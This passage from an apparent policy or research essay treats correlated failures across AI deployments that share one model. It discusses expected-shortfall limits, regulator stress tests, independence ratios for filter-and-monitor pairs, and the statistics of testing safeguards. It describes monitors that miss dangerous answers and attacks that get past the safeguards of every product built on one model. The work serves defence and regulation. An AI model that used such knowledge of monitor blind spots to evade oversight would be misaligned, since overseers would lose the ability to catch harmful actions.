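Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, make a general version of this argument for large numbers of AI agents that use the same underlying model. They measure risk by expected shortfall, the average over the worst cases, and find that adding agents cannot reduce it below a certain level. Their numbers are illustrative, and although both work in the US Federal Reserve System, the views are their own.

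Suppose 10,000 deployments each have a 1 percent chance of failing in a given year, and half of that chance comes from a flaw in the shared model that would hit all of them at once. In the worst 1 percent of years, about half of the deployments fail on average, and the same would be true of a million deployments. If all the failures were independent, about 1.3 percent of the 10,000 would fail in those years, and that fraction would approach 1 percent as the number of deployments grew. Nagaraj and Lee add that a shared model is an attractive target, because an attacker who finds one weakness can use it everywhere.

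They conclude that monitoring cannot remove the floor, and that only prevention or less dependence on a single model can. For irreversible harm, this conclusion rests partly on the assumption that review cannot intercept the harmful action. A developer could rebut that assumption by showing that a human reviewer sees every such action in time to stop it.

Correlation can sometimes reduce risk. Attackers who can choose among five public models need only one weak model, and five models with separate flaws give them more chances than five with the same flaw. In the table, the chance of at least 1,000 deaths is five times as high when the failures are independent. Correlation can also reduce the risk of human extinction, which can happen only once, so the calculation for three companies at a monthly cap gives the highest total when their risks are independent.

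When failures interact, the total expected harm also no longer equals the sum of the expected harms from each failure alone. Five attacks in one week could overwhelm hospitals that would cope with one attack a year for five years. In that case, correlation raises the expected harm as well.

### A limit on the total, stress tests and measured diversity

The direct remedy is to apply a limit to all companies together. This is easy for expected harm, because a regulator can add up the companies' figures. It is much harder for an exceedance limit. In the example, the five companies' separate curves are compatible with almost any probability of 5,000 deaths between zero and 1 in 100,000. To calculate the actual probability, the regulator needs a joint risk model that includes each shared component once and, within each scenario, gives it the same failure rate for every company. No company can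 build that model alone, because it would need its rivals' data. If the total risk is too high, the regulator also has to decide who must reduce it. When a shared component is the cause, its supplier is the obvious choice, since one repair would help every company that uses it.

A stress test requires less information. The regulator describes one shared failure, such as an attack that gets past the safeguards of every product based on a certain model for a week, and asks each company how much harm would follow. Adding the answers gives the total harm without estimating the failure's probability. The US terrorism insurance programme used this approach for a hypothetical car bomb in Atlanta. The regulator could then cap the total for any one failure.

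Nagaraj and Lee compare a bottom-up measure of risk with a top-down stress projection for the whole fleet of agents. Vaid's networks are a smaller stress test, and a developer could copy the design by planting a misbehaving agent in its own system. Stress tests cover only the failures that somebody thinks of, and companies that answer them separately may overlook interactions such as the overwhelmed hospitals.

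Regulators can also ask for evidence that two safeguards are independent instead of accepting the claim. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, warns that using a different vendor is weak evidence, because vendors train on much of the same public data. Ghanem proposes a ratio for when one model checks another's work. The developer measures how often the checker misses the first model's flaws and divides this by how often it misses flaws from an independent source. A ratio of 1 indicates independence. In the example with the filter and the monitor, the ratio would be about 50, because the monitor misses 1 in 1,000 dangerous answers overall but about 1 in 20 of those that get past the filter.

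Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, try to predict shared errors without looking for errors. They compress models' answers to open-ended questions and measure how much structure each pair of models has in common. Across 38 models and ten benchmarks, pairs with less in common shared fewer wrong answers, even after adjustments for ability and similarity of meaning. The rank correlation between difference and shared errors was only −0.22. The most different pairs still shared more wrong answers than chance would produce, though the excess was about half that of the most similar pairs. The measure could help a developer choose between two candidate monitors, but it cannot support a claim that their failures are independent.

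Measured diversity can justify choosing a safeguard that looks worse when tested alone. Suppose the developer replaces the monitor with one that fails ten times as often, once in 100, but shares no causes of failure with the filter. The monitor and filter now fail together once in 100,000 times instead of once in 20,000. An independent replacement is better as long as it fails less than about 1 time in 20. Ghanem notes that conventional analysis programs and mathematical proofs can provide such independence for the types of flaw they cover. Dung and Mai argue that research should often prioritize a less reliable technique with unusual weaknesses over a more reliable one with common weaknesses.

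A shortage of tests makes the overlap hard to measure, as it does for any small probability. Suppose the filter fails once in 1,000 dangerous requests. If the monitor catches all of 60 dangerous answers that got past the filter, the developer can be 95 percent confident that it misses fewer than 5 percent of them, which supports a joint failure rate below one in 20,000. To support one in a million, the monitor would have to catch 3,000 in a row. Collecting that many filter failures takes 3 million dangerous requests, as many as testing both safeguards together. Deliberate attacks on the filter would produce failures much faster, but the developer would then have to show that those failures are at least as hard for the monitor to catch as the ones real attackers will find.
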